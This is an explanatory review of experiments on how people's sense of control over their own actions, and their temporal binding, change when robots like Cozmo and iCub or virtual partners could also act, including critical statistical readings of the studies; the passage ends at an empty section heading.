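# Agnieszka Wykowska on robots, attributed agency and the human sense of agency

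## What is the sense of agency, and why might a robot change it?

Agnieszka Wykowska is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how people's minds respond to robots. She leads the unit Social Cognition in Human-Robot Interaction at the Italian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Genoa. In 2016, according to her IIT profile page, *Agnieszka Wykowska*, she won a Starting Grant from the European Research Council for a project called InStance. The name refers to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a thing's behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who says a chess program "wants" to save its queen is taking that stance, regardless of how the program works.

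Much of Wykowska's research concerns how people change when they treat a machine as having intentions. In 2012 she and three colleagues studied how people shift their attention to follow another's gaze. The shift was larger when participants believed that a human controlled the agent they were watching than when they believed it was a computer program. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, with Wykowska as last author, start from findings like this one and examine how people experience their own actions.

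The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. When a woman flicks a switch and the lamp comes on, she feels, without thinking about it, that she turned on the light. The feeling may weaken if the lamp comes on two seconds late, or if someone is standing at a second switch across the room. It can also be wrong, since a man who presses the button in a lift just as the doors begin to close by themselves may feel that he closed them, and people sometimes do things without feeling that they did.

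### The comparator account

The best-known explanation of this feeling comes from research on how people learn and control movements. According to the meta-analysis *Neural correlates of sense of agency in motor control* (2020), as the brain sends a motor command to the muscles, it predicts what the movement will bring about. It then compares this prediction with the sensations the movement produces, such as the feel of the switch, the click and the light. The person feels in control if the two match; otherwise, the movement or its effect seems to come from elsewhere.

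Several experiments fit this picture. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026), a paper about magicians, describes a 1999 experiment in which participants moved one hand and two linked robotic arms turned the movement into a touch on the other palm. The touch felt stronger the more the apparatus delayed or displaced it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes another experiment, in which participants steered a cursor with a joystick while the computer bent the path they saw. Once the distortion passed 50 degrees, they attributed the movement to another agent.

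Few researchers now think that the comparison alone explains the sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe a view called cue integration, in which people combine signals from their own movements with information about the situation, giving more weight to more reliable cues. These cues include beliefs. In one study they cite, participants who believed that someone else had caused an effect showed a weaker implicit sense of agency for their own actions. The sense of agency also depends on how easy the action was to choose and whether it succeeded.

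### Control ratings and temporal binding

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask participants, after each action, to rate how much control they felt over the outcome. These ratings are explicit measures because people reflect and then report, and what they know about the situation can influence their answers.

Temporal binding, also called intentional binding, is an implicit measure because participants are not asked about control. In the original version, they watch a clock with a moving hand, press a key, and hear a tone shortly after. They then report where the hand was at the key press or at the tone. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that people judged a voluntary key press to be later than it was and its tone to be earlier, so the interval between them seemed shorter than it was. With involuntary movements, the interval seemed longer than it was. In newer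 versions without the clock, participants estimate the interval or hold down a key for as long as it seemed to last.

Psychologists commonly link the two measures to two layers of experience: a low-level feeling of being the one who acts, which needs no thought, and a considered judgement about who did what. Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, say binding measures the sense of causing an event and ratings measure the sense of being in control. Ciardo and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, associating binding with authorship and control ratings with a feeling that varies with how complicated the decision was. On either account, a person can be quite sure of having caused something and still feel little control over it.

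Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency at all. They originally interpreted it as an effect of intention, which makes an action and its effect seem closer together in time. But Buehner reported in 2012 that binding also occurs when a mechanical cause produces the effect, without any intentional action. Other groups have since found that binding can be as strong for passive movements, in which something else moves the participant's body, as for voluntary ones. Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of agency in joint action*, list studies in which people showed binding while only watching someone else act.

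Prediction has its own influence on binding. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which a key press usually produced a tone for some participants and rarely did for others. When the tone was likely, binding appeared even on trials without one. Toida also discusses Tanaka's 2024 proposal that an observer infers how probable it is that two events share a cause, and remembers them as closer together the more probable that seems. On this account, intention matters only as one of several reasons to believe in a causal connection.

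The case for keeping binding as a measure depends on careful comparison. If two conditions have the same causal structure and timing, and only one includes a voluntary action, any extra binding in that condition plausibly has to do with agency. Le and colleagues use binding in this way and acknowledge the debate. Their caution seems right. In work with robots, a difference in binding between two conditions is therefore informative only if the conditions do not also differ in how predictable the effect was or in how clearly the action caused it.

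Some studies measure brain activity instead. An event-related potential is the average electrical brain response, recorded by electroencephalography (EEG), around an event such as a key press or a tone. Researchers use the N1, an early component of the response to sounds, as an indirect measure of the sense of agency because it is thought to reflect the predictions on which the comparator account depends (Roselli et al., 2026). Another component, the feedback-related negativity, follows feedback about an action's outcome. Researchers treat its size as a sign of how closely the person is monitoring outcomes.

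### When another person could have acted

Social psychologists have known for decades that people feel less responsible, or act less, when others could act in their place. They call this diffusion of responsibility. A bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, and people put less effort into a task when they share it with a group, which is known as social loafing. *Social Agency as a continuum*, a review that classifies how other agents affect the sense of agency, suggests that a reduced sense of agency may underlie such behaviour.

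Another explanation involves no change in the sense of agency. People may feel fully in control when they act, then shift the blame if the result is bad. Frederike Beyer, then at University College London, worked with Sidarus and other colleagues to distinguish between these explanations in *Beyond self-serving bias* (2017). Participants had to stop a ball from rolling off the end of a slope. They believed that a second player in an adjoining room could also stop it, but the researchers had programmed that player's moves in advance. Participants lost points for stopping the ball, but lost more if it crashed. They reported less control over the outcome when the other player could have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. Their feedback-related negativity was also smaller, which suggests that they followed the results of their own actions less closely.

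The second experiment, *Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018), replaced the ball with a balloon that inflated towards a pin. The robot studies are modelled directly on its design. The analysis covered 20 people who played inside a brain scanner, and 19 others played outside it. Each played 60 trials, half alone and half with a co-player whose avatar appeared next to their own. Participants who pressed a button to stop the balloon lost between 1 and 30 points, usually fewer if they waited longer. If it burst, they lost 80 to 99 points. If the co-player stopped it, they lost nothing. Waiting until the last moment was risky because the balloon sped up unpredictably. A red frame around a player's avatar showed who had stopped the balloon.

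At the end of every trial, participants answered the question "How much control did you feel over the outcome?" on a scale from 1 to 8. Beyer and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the participant had stopped the balloon, so the co-player had done nothing. Even so, ratings in the scanner group were modestly lower on social trials, by an estimated 0.54 points, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval (0.12 to 0.95). Ratings fell by about the same amount when the loss was one standard deviation larger than usual. In the group outside the scanner, the average drop on social trials was smaller, at 0.26 points, though the two groups did not differ reliably.

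Blame-shifting does not explain these results well. If people used the co-player as an excuse, the drop should have been steepest after heavy losses, but it was about the same whatever the loss. A later study of decisions made alone, in pairs and in groups, *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (2022), also suggests that blame-shifting is not the cause. Its 40 participants took more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but deciding with others did not increase this bias.

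The comparator account does not explain the drop either, at least not by itself. In both kinds of trial, the participant pressed the button, the balloon stopped, and the frame lit up as expected, so prediction and feedback matched equally well. Beyer and colleagues place the cause of the lower ratings before the button press.

### Beyer's model

In their model, when someone else could act, a person thinks about what the other might do, such as whether she will stop the balloon and how long she will wait. These thoughts interfere with choosing what to do and when. The choice becomes less fluent, which makes the person feel less control over what follows. Beyer and colleagues compare the effect to doing two tasks at once.

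The last link has support from non-social experiments, in which participants have no one to share responsibility with. People feel less control over the effect of a key press when a misleading cue has just primed the wrong response, or when distracting symbols next to the target call for a different one. Holding items in memory during the task also lowers the sense of agency.

The brain scans partly support the rest of the chain. While the balloon inflated, the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction were more active in social trials than in solo trials. Both regions tend to be active when people think about other minds, so this fits the first link. Precuneus activity was also higher on trials with lower control ratings, although this result missed the usual significance threshold after the researchers corrected for testing four regions (p = 0.068). But they found no evidence that the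 co-player affected the ratings through precuneus activity (p = 0.4). They suggest that social trials raised this activity so consistently that it varied too little for the test to detect an effect.

The evidence is weakest for the middle link, the claim that a co-player makes choosing harder. The experiment had no direct measure of how hard the choice felt. Response times could not serve as one, because participants who waited longer usually lost fewer points and therefore felt more in control. Earlier work had linked a second brain region, the left angular gyrus, to disrupted action selection, and in this experiment too it was more active when ratings were low. If a co-player makes choosing harder in the way a misleading cue does, one would expect the co-player's presence to affect activity in this region, but the experiment detected no difference. Beyer and colleagues therefore revised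 the model so that the angular gyrus tracks only kinds of difficulty that do not depend on other people.

A rival explanation is that participants could reasonably report less control on social trials simply because their own press makes less difference to the outcome. If they fail to press on a solo trial, the balloon is certain to burst, but on a social trial the co-player might still step in. This explanation doesn't require participants to think about the co-player's mind. To separate the two explanations, an experiment needs something that can also change the outcome but that nobody would think has plans.

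### The prediction for robots

Robots are a useful case because people's view of them is unsettled. Ciardo and colleagues distinguish between seeing a robot as an agent, which can plan and act, and attributing intentional agency to it, which means believing its actions follow from its own goals. People sometimes do the first without the second. The brain imaging evidence is ambiguous. In a 2015 study that Ciardo and colleagues cite, watching two humans interact engaged a region associated with working out what someone is thinking, while watching a human with a robot engaged regions associated with familiar social scripts, including the precuneus. Beyer and colleagues had interpreted activity in the precuneus as a sign of thinking about the other player, so activity there is a poor guide to how a person sees a robot.

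Control ratings offered another way to test whether people see a robot as an intentional agent. If they do, they should represent what it might do, and this should interfere with their own choice just as a human partner does. They should then feel less in control beside the robot, even on trials in which it never moves. A passive device that can change the outcome equally well has no intentions to represent, so it should not reduce felt control.

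## Do people feel less in control when a robot could also act?

In 2020, Ciardo and colleagues tested this prediction with Cozmo, a small toy robot with wheels, a lift and a display that shows a simple face. Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues had piloted the task with 18 people in *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot interaction* (2018). Participants' average control rating was 6.47 when they played alone and 6.21 when Cozmo could also act. The 2020 study kept the game almost unchanged and added comparisons with an air pump and a human partner.

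### The balloon game with Cozmo

The participant sat facing Cozmo across a screen that lay flat on the table. Each player had a tap-sensitive cube beside the screen and started with 2,500 points. A message at the start of each trial showed whether it was individual or joint, and the cubes in use lit up. A red balloon appeared and, half a second later, began to grow towards a pin, speeding up unpredictably as in Beyer's version of the game.

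The participant could stop the balloon at any moment by tapping the cube, but lost points for every tap. Stopping it at 17 per cent of its full size or less meant losing 46 to 60 points. The loss fell in steps as the balloon grew, to between 1 and 15 points once it had passed half its full size. If the balloon burst, the participant lost 80 to 100 points. The computer picked the exact loss at random within each range, so participants could influence how much they lost but not determine the exact number.

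In joint trials Cozmo could also stop the balloon, and if it did, the participant lost no points. The researchers programmed the robot to act in 36 of the 60 joint trials, and only if the participant had not tapped by the time the balloon was 90 per cent of the way through its inflation. If neither player acted, both lost the same number of points. Trials came in blocks of ten. Cozmo backed away from its cube and went into sleep mode before each individual block, then woke up and returned to its place before the next joint block.

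Suppose a participant taps the cube in a joint trial when the balloon is at 60 per cent of its full size. The balloon stays at that size for a second, and a dot on the screen turns blue to show that the participant, not Cozmo, stopped it. The screen then shows a loss of, say, 9 points, and the participant rates how much control they felt over that loss, from 1 (no control) to 8 (full control). As in Beyer's study, the main comparison used only trials that the participant had ended.

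### Robot, air pump and human partner

The thirty participants in the first experiment gave an average rating of 6.50 in individual trials and 6.23 in joint trials (p = 0.002). The drop is small, about 4 per cent of the scale's range. Participants lost slightly fewer points per tap in joint trials, which should have raised their ratings, so worse results do not explain the drop. The drop was no steeper after heavy losses, as in the human study by Beyer and colleagues.

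In the second experiment, 30 other people played the game with two air pumps on the table instead of a robot. One pump had a price tag to make it look new. It inflated the balloon until it burst unless the participant pressed the space bar. The researchers described the other, old pump as broken. It sometimes stopped before the balloon reached the pin, and then the participant lost nothing. These breakdowns followed the same schedule as Cozmo's taps, so the old pump could prevent a loss by breaking down, just as Cozmo could by tapping. Participants' ratings averaged 5.82 with the new pump and 5.72 with the old one, which was not a significant difference.

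In the third experiment, thirty new participants played with Cozmo on one day and with a person on another, and half of them played with the robot first. The person was working with the researchers and sat with their face hidden, so participants saw only a hand. Cues through headphones told the person when to act, so that the timing matched the robot's. The analysis excluded four participants because the robot had stopped working during their session. For the other 26, the average rating across both partners was 6.58 in individual trials and 6.28 in joint trials (p = 0.004). The drop did not differ significantly between the robot and the human (p = 0.14).

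Ciardo and colleagues conclude from the three results together that participants must have attributed intentional agency to Cozmo. They argue from the pump experiment that having a device present that might end the trial is not enough to reduce felt control. Participants might still have seen Cozmo only as something that acts, without thinking that it had goals. The researchers take the third experiment to rule this out, because the robot lowered ratings about as much as a human did. They suggest that a drop in control ratings could be a marker that someone has adopted the intentional stance towards a machine.

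### Does the pattern show attributed intention?

The argument depends on the robot having a larger effect than the pump, but Ciardo and colleagues never compare the two effects directly. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. For this report, we made a rough comparison from the published figures. The researchers' statistical models put the robot's effect at 0.29 points (t = 3.34) and the old pump's at 0.09 points (t below 1). Dividing each effect by its t value gives a standard error of about 0.087 for the robot and more than 0.09 for the pump. The difference between the effects, 0.20 points, therefore has a standard error of at least about 0.125. This puts the difference at most about 1.6 standard errors from zero, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The robot may well have had a larger effect, but the data are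 also compatible with no difference.

The pump experiment also differed from the robot experiment in ways unrelated to intention. Participants pressed a key instead of tapping a cube, and they heard a pump running throughout and a beep when it broke down. They stopped the balloon earlier with the old pump than with the new one, whereas Cozmo had made no such difference in the first experiment. Their ratings averaged 5.78 across both pumps, compared with 6.39 in the first experiment. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that calling one pump faulty made the whole set-up seem unreliable, so people acted sooner, lost more points and felt less in control. This is plausible, but it makes the pump a weaker comparison, because if the faulty pump also lowered ratings on trials with the new one, it could have hidden a difference between the two.

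Another study without robots, *How Social Contexts Affect Cognition* (Sidarus, Travers and colleagues, 2020), gives the pump result some support. It compared a situation in which another participant might intervene with one in which a mechanical device might break down. When the outcome was relatively good, only the possible intervention by a person reduced felt control. So people seem to treat a possible human action differently from a possible fault, at least sometimes. The study leaves open whether they treat a robot more like the person or the device.

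The non-significant interaction in the comparison with a human partner does not show that the robot and the human had equal effects. Its confidence interval extends to a difference of 0.18 points, more than half of the estimated 0.33-point drop. Even identical drops would not show that participants attributed intentions to Cozmo. A human partner both acts and has goals, so if seeing a partner act is enough to lower felt control, a human and a robot should lower it equally. To test whether attributed goals matter, a study would need a partner that people see as acting but not as having goals.

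The instructions also matter. Ciardo and colleagues call any attribution of intention spontaneous because, unlike the researchers in some earlier studies, they did not tell participants that a human controlled the robot. But they did say that Cozmo was trying to improve its score in every game, and they showed it in a ranking alongside other players. Participants had therefore heard that the robot had a goal before the first trial, and the results don't show how they would have seen Cozmo otherwise.

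There is little direct evidence of what participants thought about the robot. After the robot session in the third experiment, they completed the Godspeed questionnaire, which uses pairs of opposite adjectives to measure anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. None of these scores correlated significantly with control ratings. If people feel less control because they see a robot as having a mind, one might expect those who found Cozmo more lifelike or intelligent to rate their control lower.

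However, this was a weak test. With 26 people, only a correlation of roughly 0.4 or stronger would have reached significance. The researchers also used each person's average rating in joint trials rather than the drop from individual to joint trials. Someone who tends to give high ratings can still have a high joint average even if the robot's presence lowers it considerably. Neither the questionnaire nor any other part of the study measured the intentional stance. Ciardo and colleagues reply that people may differ in how readily they take that stance towards robots, and these differences could still affect felt control. They propose comparing people with different expertise, such as robotics engineers and historians.

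They also acknowledge that participants rated their control after seeing how many points they had lost. The robot might have changed how participants felt while acting, or only how they judged their control afterwards. The researchers argue that the two conditions differed only during the action phase, so something about planning or carrying out the action must have affected the later judgement. This does not quite follow, because participants still knew when they gave their ratings whether Cozmo could have stepped in, and they could have reasoned then that their own tap had mattered less.

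### Brain activity before and after the tap

If thinking about the robot's possible actions makes it harder to choose what to do, as in Beyer's model, some sign of this should appear before the participant acts. Hinz, Ciardo and Wykowska (2021) looked for one by recording EEG during the balloon game with Cozmo (*ERP markers of action planning and outcome monitoring in human–robot interaction*). They analysed data from 27 people, again using only trials in which the participant had stopped the balloon.

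Before a voluntary movement, a slow negative voltage called the readiness potential builds up over the top of the head. Its early part tends to be larger when choosing an action is more demanding. Hinz and colleagues measured this part from 2.5 to 0.5 seconds before the key press, and it averaged −1.65 microvolts in joint trials and −1.01 in individual trials (p = 0.03). They attribute the difference to choosing the action rather than preparing the hand to move, because a later component linked to hand preparation did not differ between conditions. But that component was not reliably present in either condition, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence for their interpretation.

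This is the closest the robot studies come to showing that a partner makes choosing harder, but Hinz and colleagues themselves point to a simpler source of difficulty. In individual trials, participants could stop the balloon or let it burst. In joint trials, they could also leave it to Cozmo. This third option could make the decision harder even if participants never thought about what the robot wanted. A pump that sometimes broke down would add an option in much the same way, but the EEG study had no pump condition.

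The robot's presence also changed responses to the points display. The P1, an early visual response about a tenth of a second after the loss appeared, was smaller in joint trials, as the researchers had predicted. They took this as a sign that participants paid less attention to the result. They expected the visual N1, which follows a few hundredths of a second later, to be smaller too, but it was larger (−2.67 microvolts compared with −1.39). Because the N1 varied with expected and actual losses only when participants played alone, they argue that participants were still less responsive to results in joint trials. That may be right, but they arrived at this explanation after the main prediction had failed.

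The feedback-related negativity did not differ on average between joint and individual trials, whereas in Beyer's first study it was smaller overall with a human co-player. Larger losses produced a larger negativity when participants played alone but a smaller one in joint trials. Hinz and colleagues suggest this could reflect a self-serving bias, in which people treat bad results as less their own when someone else is involved. The control ratings in the earlier balloon studies showed no sign of such a bias.

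Participants in the EEG study also rated their control on every trial, but Hinz and colleagues left these ratings out of the analysis. The paper therefore does not show whether people with a larger readiness potential in joint trials also felt less in control. The researchers also did not measure whether participants attributed intentions to Cozmo, and they say they cannot draw conclusions about the role of such attributions.

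### A partner without a body

Ciardo and colleagues thought Cozmo's physical body might be important. Earlier studies had often found that people respond differently to a computer partner than to a human one. Ciardo and colleagues proposed that people find it hard to connect a computer's command, given in a digital environment, with an effect in the physical world. A robot that moves and taps a cube makes the connection visible. They thought a body may help people see a machine as an agent but is not sufficient, since the pumps had one too.

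Le and colleagues ran a similar game online, without a robot. Participants had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. In some blocks they played alone, and in others with "Bobby", a virtual partner shown as a smiling emoji. The researchers introduced Bobby in a way that encouraged participants to see it as an intentional agent. Bobby was actually a program that stopped the circle on 30 per cent of the shared trials, and only after the circle had grown past 80 per cent of its maximum size.

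Participants rated their control on a scale from 1 to 100. In the first experiment, with 123 people in the analysis, the average fell from 68.7 when they played alone to 63.5 with Bobby. In the second, with 102 people, it fell from 71.6 to 62.0. In other blocks of the second experiment, Bobby watched but could not intervene, and the average was 69.7, which was not significantly different from playing alone and clearly higher than when Bobby could act.

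People can therefore feel less in control beside an artificial partner that has no body. This counts against the idea that the effect requires a body, though a body could still make it stronger. Le and colleagues did not compare Bobby with a physical robot, and it would be unwise to compare the size of their effect with that found with Cozmo because the scales and tasks differed.

Temporal binding was stronger when Bobby could also have acted, even though participants reported less control over the result. Participants used the space bar to reproduce the interval between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle's change of colour. A shorter reproduction indicated stronger binding. In the first experiment, they reproduced 98 per cent of the real interval when they had acted alone and 91 per cent when Bobby could also have acted. In the second, the figures were 89 and 84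 per cent.

The evidence for stronger binding is weaker than the evidence for lower ratings. Both differences were statistically significant, but the combined binding data from the two experiments were only about three times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Binding while Bobby watched fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either. We can therefore be less sure that Bobby's ability to act caused the difference in binding than that it caused the difference in control ratings.

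Le and colleagues suggest that binding grew stronger in shared trials because participants who stopped the circle chose to act when they could have left it to Bobby. Earlier studies had found stronger binding when people had more options. Mental effort alone would not easily explain the result, since an earlier experiment found that a heavier mental load weakens binding. If Le and colleagues are right, the extra option that may have made choosing harder in the EEG study could also strengthen the felt link between action and effect.

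The online experiments had no equivalent of the broken pump. Le and colleagues included blocks in which participants only watched the circle stop by itself, but none in which participants could act and a fault might also stop the circle. The watching condition shows that Bobby's ability to intervene mattered and that its presence alone was not enough. This could be because participants thought about Bobby's intentions, or because they simply recognised that their own action was no longer the only way to avoid the worst loss. Scores on a questionnaire about people's general tendency to see human qualities in animals, objects and machines did not help to decide between these explanations, as they had almost no correlation with control ratings (r = −0.04).

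Thomas Burke, a co-author of that study, had tried to vary the partner's apparent intentions more directly. *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners* (Burke, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants stopped a ball rolling down a slope, alone or with a partner. Burke told one group that the partner was another person, a second that it was a robot with human-like motives and emotions, and a third that it was a computer the experimenter had programmed in advance. A program controlled the partner in every case. Average ratings fell from 78.7 alone to 61.7 with the supposed human, and from 82.2 to 67.0 with the supposed robot. They also fell with the computer, although Burke had reasoned that they should not if the partner's intentions were what mattered.

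This is the most direct challenge to Ciardo and colleagues' explanation, but it is not decisive, because people who are told that a computer follows a program may still treat it as a social partner. Burke cites research in which people applied gender stereotypes and rules of reciprocity to ordinary computers. Even so, if a program that people know to be pre-set can lower control ratings, a drop in those ratings is poor evidence that someone believes a machine has intentions. The researchers also presented the programmed computer as a partner who could act, whereas the broken pump could only fail.

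## When do people feel agency over a robot's actions, or together with it?

In the balloon game, a robot partner affected how much control people felt over their own actions. Other studies examine whether people can feel some agency over what the robot does. Someone who watches a friend reach for a light switch may faintly feel as if she were turning on the light too. Psychologists call this a vicarious sense of agency. In *Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2026) distinguish this feeling, which doesn't require a shared goal, from a sense of joint agency, the feeling of shared control that can arise when partners act in a common task, such as carrying a sofa.

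Researchers usually measure both kinds of agency with time estimates because, as Roselli and colleagues point out, it would be strange to ask people how much control they felt over something a machine did. The estimates are used to test for temporal binding between the partner's action and its effect. These studies often have no ratings to compare binding with, so the dispute over what binding measures matters more here than in the balloon studies.

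### A computer behind a curtain

Obhi and Hall ran an influential early experiment with a computer partner in 2011. Participants tapped a touchpad whenever they chose, and a tone followed. They thought that their partner, a person or a computer behind a curtain, could also trigger the tone. The participant always triggered it, according to the 2017 review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, but false feedback led participants to believe that their partner sometimes had.

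Limerick and colleagues report that participants showed binding with a human partner whether or not they believed they had caused the tone. This suggested a shared "we-agency". Participants showed no binding with the computer, even when they correctly believed they had caused the tone. The second result is more surprising, because people normally show binding for their own key presses.

A later experiment with Cozmo only partly matches it. In her doctoral thesis, *Vicarious Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Roselli (2021) describes a task in which participants could press a key themselves or leave it to the robot. Participants perceived their own key presses as shifted towards the tone by 55 milliseconds when they worked alone and by 20 milliseconds when Cozmo could also press (p = 0.04). But the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by about the same amount in both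 cases, 87 and 83 milliseconds. Roselli suggests that participants may have timed their own presses more accurately because people often perform better in company. Binding grew stronger in the online study with the virtual partner Bobby, so a machine partner does not always weaken it.

### Cozmo and iCub press a key

Roselli gives two explanations for why the effect is missing with computers. The first is that a computer has no moving part for people to watch. When people see someone press a key, they may represent the movement using the same processes that plan their own movements, and so predict its result. A computer's hidden command gives them no movement to represent. The second is that people do not attribute intentions to computers.

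In *Intentions with actions*, Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022) tested both explanations with Cozmo. The robot produced a tone by physically pressing a key in one experiment and by sending a Bluetooth command in the other. Participants reported when the robot had acted or when the tone had sounded. Before the task, the researchers measured how readily each participant attributed intentions to the robot.

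When participants judged the tone, binding appeared only if Cozmo had physically pressed the key. When they judged the robot's action, the Bluetooth command produced the reverse of binding. These results support the idea that people need an action they can represent. Attributed intention predicted binding with both the key press and the Bluetooth command when participants judged the tone, but only with the key press when they judged the action. The comparison does not isolate movement, though, because a physical key press also gives people a clear event that helps them predict the tone.

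In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) repeated the action part of the task with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot that has hands, whereas Cozmo presses keys with its lift. They tested 34 people and analysed data from 31. Participants either pressed a key themselves while iCub was in another room or watched iCub press one, and then reported where the clock hand had been. In some blocks, a tone followed each press after 250 milliseconds.

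Key presses seemed about 15 milliseconds later on average when a tone followed, which is a sign of binding. Roselli and colleagues conclude that binding for iCub's actions was comparable to binding for participants' own, because the difference was not significant, though it was very close to significance (p = 0.05). Their statistical model implies binding of about 19 milliseconds for people's own presses and 11 for iCub's. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 16.7 milliseconds, so the data are compatible with no difference, but also with a difference larger than the estimated binding for iCub's presses.

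The result for attributed intention does not depend on that comparison. Participants had filled in a questionnaire about how much they attribute intentions to robots in general. Each extra point on its scale went with about 6 milliseconds more binding for iCub's presses. The estimate is imprecise because the analysis included only 30 people (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 12.4). The result is also a correlation, and people who readily see intentions in robots may differ in other ways, such as how closely they watch a robot's hand. To find out whether attributed intention causes binding, researchers have to change how people see the robot.

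### Changing how people see the robot

In *Observed non-humanoid robot actions induce vicarious agency when perceived as social actors*, Pascolini, Bayliss and colleagues (2025) studied vicarious agency with the robot Cozmo. They work at the University of East Anglia, so their study adds evidence from outside the Genoa group. In their first experiment, with 32 people, a tone followed either a key press by the participant, the experimenter or Cozmo, or another tone from the computer. Participants then held down a key to reproduce the interval. They showed more binding for Cozmo's presses than for the computer's tones (p = 0.037), but less than for the experimenter's presses. The scores for Cozmo formed two clusters, with some participants responding to the robot much as they did to a person and others much as they did to the computer.

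Pascolini and colleagues suspected that the first cluster had taken the intentional stance. In a second experiment, they assigned 112 people to one of two versions of a five-minute game. Participants slid a cube towards Cozmo and tried to pull it away before the robot tapped it. In the social version, Cozmo seemed to act by itself and showed joy or disappointment at the result. In the mechanical version, participants could see the experimenter controlling it. All participants then did the timing task from the first experiment.

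Binding for Cozmo's presses was stronger after the social game than after the mechanical game (p = 0.011), while the other conditions did not differ between the groups. After the mechanical game, participants treated the interval between Cozmo's press and the tone much like the interval between two computer tones. Even after the social game, participants showed more binding for the experimenter's presses than for Cozmo's. Scores on a questionnaire about the intentional stance statistically accounted for the difference between the groups, but participants completed the questionnaire after the timing task, so the analysis cannot establish that the stance came first.

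This is strong evidence that the way people see a robot can affect binding, because Cozmo pressed the key in the same way for both groups and the interval before the tone varied at random over the same range, from half a second to a second and a half. But for the mechanical group, the experimenter stayed in view during the timing task, still controlling the robot. Some participants may have timed the interval from the experimenter's movement rather than from Cozmo's press. That would have made the interval seem longer, just as weaker binding would.

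Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, found a similar pattern when people shared a task with iCub. Some participants first had a social encounter with the robot, which talked to them, looked at them and watched videos with them. Others met it as a mechanical device. Only the social encounter led to a sense of joint agency, judging by participants' time estimates. EEG recordings suggested that these participants predicted the results of iCub's actions about as accurately as the results of their own. If so, seeing the robot as intentional may affect binding by changing what people predict.

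### Binding without attributed intention

Three studies from 2026 are harder to explain by attributed intention. In *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues (2026) had participants share a task with another person and with a humanoid robot that a person was controlling, so the robot's movements had human timing. In one session the researchers told participants that a person controlled the robot, and in another they said it was pre-programmed.

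Neither participants' time estimates nor their brain responses differed between their own actions and their partner's in any session. Navare and colleagues conclude that human-like movement may be enough for joint agency, regardless of the intentions people attribute to the robot. They had expected participants to attribute less intention to a pre-programmed robot, but the instructions may not have had that effect. An exploratory analysis of movement-related brain activity suggested that people disengaged from the task earlier with the robot than with a human partner.

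Roselli and colleagues removed the robot and built a "ghost button", which moved down by itself when a computer sent a command. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. The 41 participants in the analysis judged this tone to be 88 milliseconds earlier, relative to its real time, than a tone that came without a button press. In a separate group of 35 people who pressed a button themselves, the shift was 105 milliseconds.

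The researchers interpret this as vicarious agency towards the computer. They argue that participants had not simply learned to associate the button with a particular sound, because binding was just as strong in the 30 per cent of trials with an unexpected pitch. They also note that in earlier studies, two external events often seemed further apart in time, even when one caused the other. But they varied only the tone's pitch, not its timing. The button always signalled the tone a quarter of a second ahead, whereas the comparison tone came without warning, so binding could reflect this difference in predictability. The researchers described the button to participants as "acting", but did not measure whether participants attributed intentions to it.

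The EEG results suggest that binding may arise differently for the ghost button than for one's own press. When people pressed the button themselves, the tone produced a smaller N1, the early response that researchers associate with motor prediction. The ghost button had no significant effect on the N1 (p = 0.08). Roselli and colleagues report that it did reduce the P2, a slightly later response, and infer that vicarious agency depends on later processing. But the P2 averages they report are −0.57 microvolts after the ghost button and −1.71 without it. Since the P2 is a positive response, these values would mean that the ghost button increased it. The reported signs may be wrong, but until that is clear, the P2 result is weak support for their interpretation.

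In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied actions that two partners controlled at once. Participants held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, and used it to press a virtual button alone, with another person or with a computer. In the shared conditions, the cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, and the arm pulled the participant's hand towards that midpoint. The computer selected a button at the start of each trial and did not switch, so it largely dragged people through the movement. A tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds after the press, and participants estimated the delay.

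On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' agreement that they had pressed the button intentionally averaged 2.57 when they acted alone, 0.24 with a person and −2.24 with the computer. But their time estimates, averaged across the three delays from the published figures, were about 495 milliseconds alone, 518 with a person and 488 with the computer, and these differences were not significant (p = 0.30, 41 people). Woolford and Suzuki argue that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the action and its effect. The computer took away most of the participants' control, but it moved so regularly that they could tell when the button would go down.

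Binding did vary among people who worked with a human partner. Those who felt they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates, relative to their estimates when acting alone, than those who did not (p = 0.007). They also tended to lead the movement. This fits the predictability account, because leaders can predict the moment of the press better than followers. It also fits the older view that binding reflects agency, because leaders had more control too.

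People's reported sense of agency can also differ from implicit measures of it when they act with robots. A 2026 conference paper by Gao, Wykowska and others, listed among IIT's publications, states in its title that a robot's expression of intentionality strengthened sensory attenuation but reduced subjective joint agency. Sensory attenuation is the weaker response people have to the effects of their own actions. A robot that seems intentional may therefore lead its partner to show brain responses that look more like a sign of shared agency, even though the partner feels less of it.

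### When own and partner actions look the same

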